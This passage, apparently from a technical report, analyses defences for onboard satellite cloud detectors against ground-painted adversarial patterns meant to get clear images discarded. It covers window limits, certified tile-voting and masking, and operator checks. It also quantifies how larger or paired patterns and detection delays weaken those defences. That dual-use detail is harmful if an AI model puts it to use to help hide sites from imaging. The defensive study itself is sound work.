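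Networks that label pixels can make widespread errors when an attacker changes the whole image. Song and colleagues describe existing networks of this type as highly vulnerable. In an example from Bouhlal and Brust, noise with a strength of 0.02 stopped the network from marking a ship properly. But whole-image noise changes the input around every pixel, so these results do not show how far a patch's effect would reach.

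The decal tests by Shrestha and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to the cloud attack. Decals that had to work on many images had little effect beyond their edges, but a decal made for a single image had a large effect there. A network of this type therefore does not automatically limit the damage to the area the decal covers.

The designer can set a firm limit by restricting how much of the image affects each pixel's label. If each label depends only on a surrounding window w pixels wide, a pattern 100 pixels wide can affect labels only within a square of this width:

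affected width = 100 + w − 1

With a 76-pixel window, a 100 by 100 pattern affects a square 175 pixels wide, or 11.7% of the image. The window would have to be at least 330 pixels wide for the pattern to push a cloudless scene over the 70% threshold. This limit applies to every pattern of that size, even if the attacker knows all the weights. It no longer holds if the network also uses information from the whole image.

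The test on a copy of PhiSat-1's imager showed that masks no longer require much extra computing time. Choosing the window is harder, because a narrow window may not show enough of the surroundings for the detector to distinguish cloud from snow.

### Defences that come with a proof

The window limit is a simple certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no pattern up to a stated size can change a given image's label. Researchers developed certified defences against patches mainly for ordinary photographs. The proofs hold for patches of any colour, whichever colours paint can reproduce, but they do not cover faint noise across the whole image.

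One method cuts the image into tiles and labels each separately. The satellite rejects the image if at least 70% of the tiles are labelled cloudy, and each tile counts equally, regardless of the network's confidence. A pattern can change only the labels of the tiles it touches, a limit that the replica's global max pooling does not impose.

The table shows the worst case for a 100 by 100 pattern whose edges are parallel to the tiles. The last column gives the largest share of tiles that can vote "cloudy" without an attack while the image remains safe from one.

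| Tile width (pixels) | Number of tiles | Tiles the pattern can touch | Safe share of cloudy tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 25 | 60% |
| 64 | 64 | 9 | 55% |
| 128 | 16 | 4 | 44% |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | None |

With 64-pixel tiles, for example, the satellite rejects an image if at least 45 tiles vote "cloudy". The pattern can change up to nine votes, so it cannot cause a rejection if no more than 35 tiles vote "cloudy" without it. A pattern at 45 degrees to the tiles can touch 12 of them, which lowers that limit to 32.

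The guarantee is harder to achieve against a 100 by 100 pixel pattern because the designer has to use small tiles. Large tiles show more of the shapes that distinguish clouds from snow, but the pattern can then affect too many of the votes. Even with small tiles, the proof covers only the pattern size the designer planned for. A 200 by 200 pattern can touch 25 of the 64-pixel tiles, which lowers the safe share from 55% to 30%. With Φsat-2's 5 m pixels, such a pattern would be only 1 km wide.

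The proof also doesn't cover errors that occur without an attack. If the detector mistakes snow for cloud in most tiles, the satellite will reject a clear image. The designer would have to measure how many ordinary clear scenes meet the condition for safety, and nobody appears to have published that figure for a cloud detector.

Voting should need little extra computation, since the tiles together contain the same pixels as the original image. Labelling tiles in orbit is also an established technique. Du, Doan and colleagues list RaVAEn, a program that labels the cloudiness of each tile aboard a D-Orbit spacecraft and runs on the same type of chip as CloudScout.

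Another method keeps the existing detector and rechecks every image it labels cloudy. The satellite covers part of the image with a plain square, runs the detector again, and repeats this with the square in other positions. If the detector labels any of the covered versions "clear", the satellite keeps the image.

For a 100 by 100 pixel pattern, 16 positions of a 203-pixel square are enough to ensure that at least one square hides the pattern completely, wherever it lies. The image covered by that square is identical to the original scene covered in the same place. If the detector labels the covered original scene clear, the attack cannot get the image deleted. The designer can check this on ordinary clear scenes before launch, and may have to retrain the detector so that the plain square does not cause errors.

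At CloudScout's speed, 16 extra runs would take about 5 seconds and use about 9 joules. Only images first labelled cloudy, about a third of the total, would need them. The square covers 16% of the image, so an overcast scene would still contain plenty of cloud and should usually keep its label. The proof fails if the attacker builds two patterns too far apart for one square to cover both, but that would take twice as much paint. If the pattern can lie at any angle, the square has to be about 235 pixels wide.

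### What can the operator check?

An operator can also look for suspicious rejections without changing the detector. The least demanding useful check is probably to send down a thumbnail of every rejected image. If the satellite averages each block of 16 by 16 pixels, a 512 by 512 image shrinks to 32 by 32, with 1/256 of the data. With 20 m pixels, each thumbnail pixel covers 320 m of ground, and the pattern is still about six pixels wide. People on the ground, or a larger network with a different design, could then check whether the scene was really overcast.

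Sending a random 1% of the rejected images at full size would be much less effective. In the example of 1,000 captures, a 1% sample of the 335 rejected images would add about 3.4 images to the downlink, an increase of 0.5%. Suppose the satellite photographs an attacked site every 15 days, 61% of the images are clear enough to use, and the pattern always works. Each pass would then have a 0.6% chance of producing a sampled image that shows the ground.

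The operator could target the sample better by having the satellite keep an image whenever the detector has rejected the same site at least five times in a row. If the rejections were independent, a normal site would meet this condition in only 0.4% of captures.

| Check | Extra images' worth of data per 1,000 captures | Increase in downlink | Average time to expose the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of rejected images | 3.4 | 0.5% | 6.8 years |
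| Fifth and later rejections in a row | 4.2 | 0.6% | 85 days |
| Thumbnail of every rejected image | 1.3 | 0.2% | 25 days |

The calculation for repeated rejections underestimates the overhead, because cloudy weather can last for weeks and some regions have long rainy seasons. The operator could set a higher number of rejections for those regions. A random sample can still be used to estimate the overall false positive rate, but this takes a long time on a small satellite. In the example, about 3% of the rejected images are false positives, so a 1% sample would contain one false positive for every 10,000 captures, which would take more than two years at 12 images a day.

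A pattern that sometimes fails may be discovered. If it works 63% of the time, as the desert pattern does, 37% of the clear images still reach the ground. On the same schedule, the first of these arrives after 67 days on average and shows the site and the pattern.

An operator can check the detector against weather data using hardly any downlink. The satellite sends only the time, place and label of each rejected image, and the operator compares them with cloud maps from geostationary weather satellites. Many of these satellites photograph the same region every 10 to 15 minutes. Their maps are coarser, but they should show whether a 10 km scene was mostly overcast. They are less reliable for thin or scattered cloud.

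To save the images as well, the satellite would have to store rejected ones until the operator had checked them. At 12 captures a day, about 28 rejected images would accumulate in a week. If an image's cloud map showed clear sky, the operator could request that image on a later pass.

Earlier images of the site offer similar evidence. If roads and coastlines appear in the same places as before, the ground must be visible. The satellite could make this comparison itself by storing a small reference image of each important site, though snow, floods and seasonal changes could cause errors.

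Finally, the operator can replace the network's weights. The uplink to a satellite is usually much slower than the downlink, because commands need little data. ResNet50, which is much larger than CloudScout, takes up 94 MB, but Du, Doan and colleagues adapted it to a new camera by changing only 1% of its weights. The new values take up about 0.9 MB, or twice that if each is sent with a 32-bit position.

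Updating a cloud detector's weights may not protect it from a pattern that fooled the previous version. Zhuang and colleagues optimised their fog on three networks, then tested it on five others with different designs, which it fooled in 52% of cases on one set of images and 84% on another. A detector with 99% of its weights unchanged would probably be more similar to its previous version than those networks were to each other. An operator who had found a pattern could add it to the training images, then search again for patterns that fool the retrained detector before uploading the new weights.
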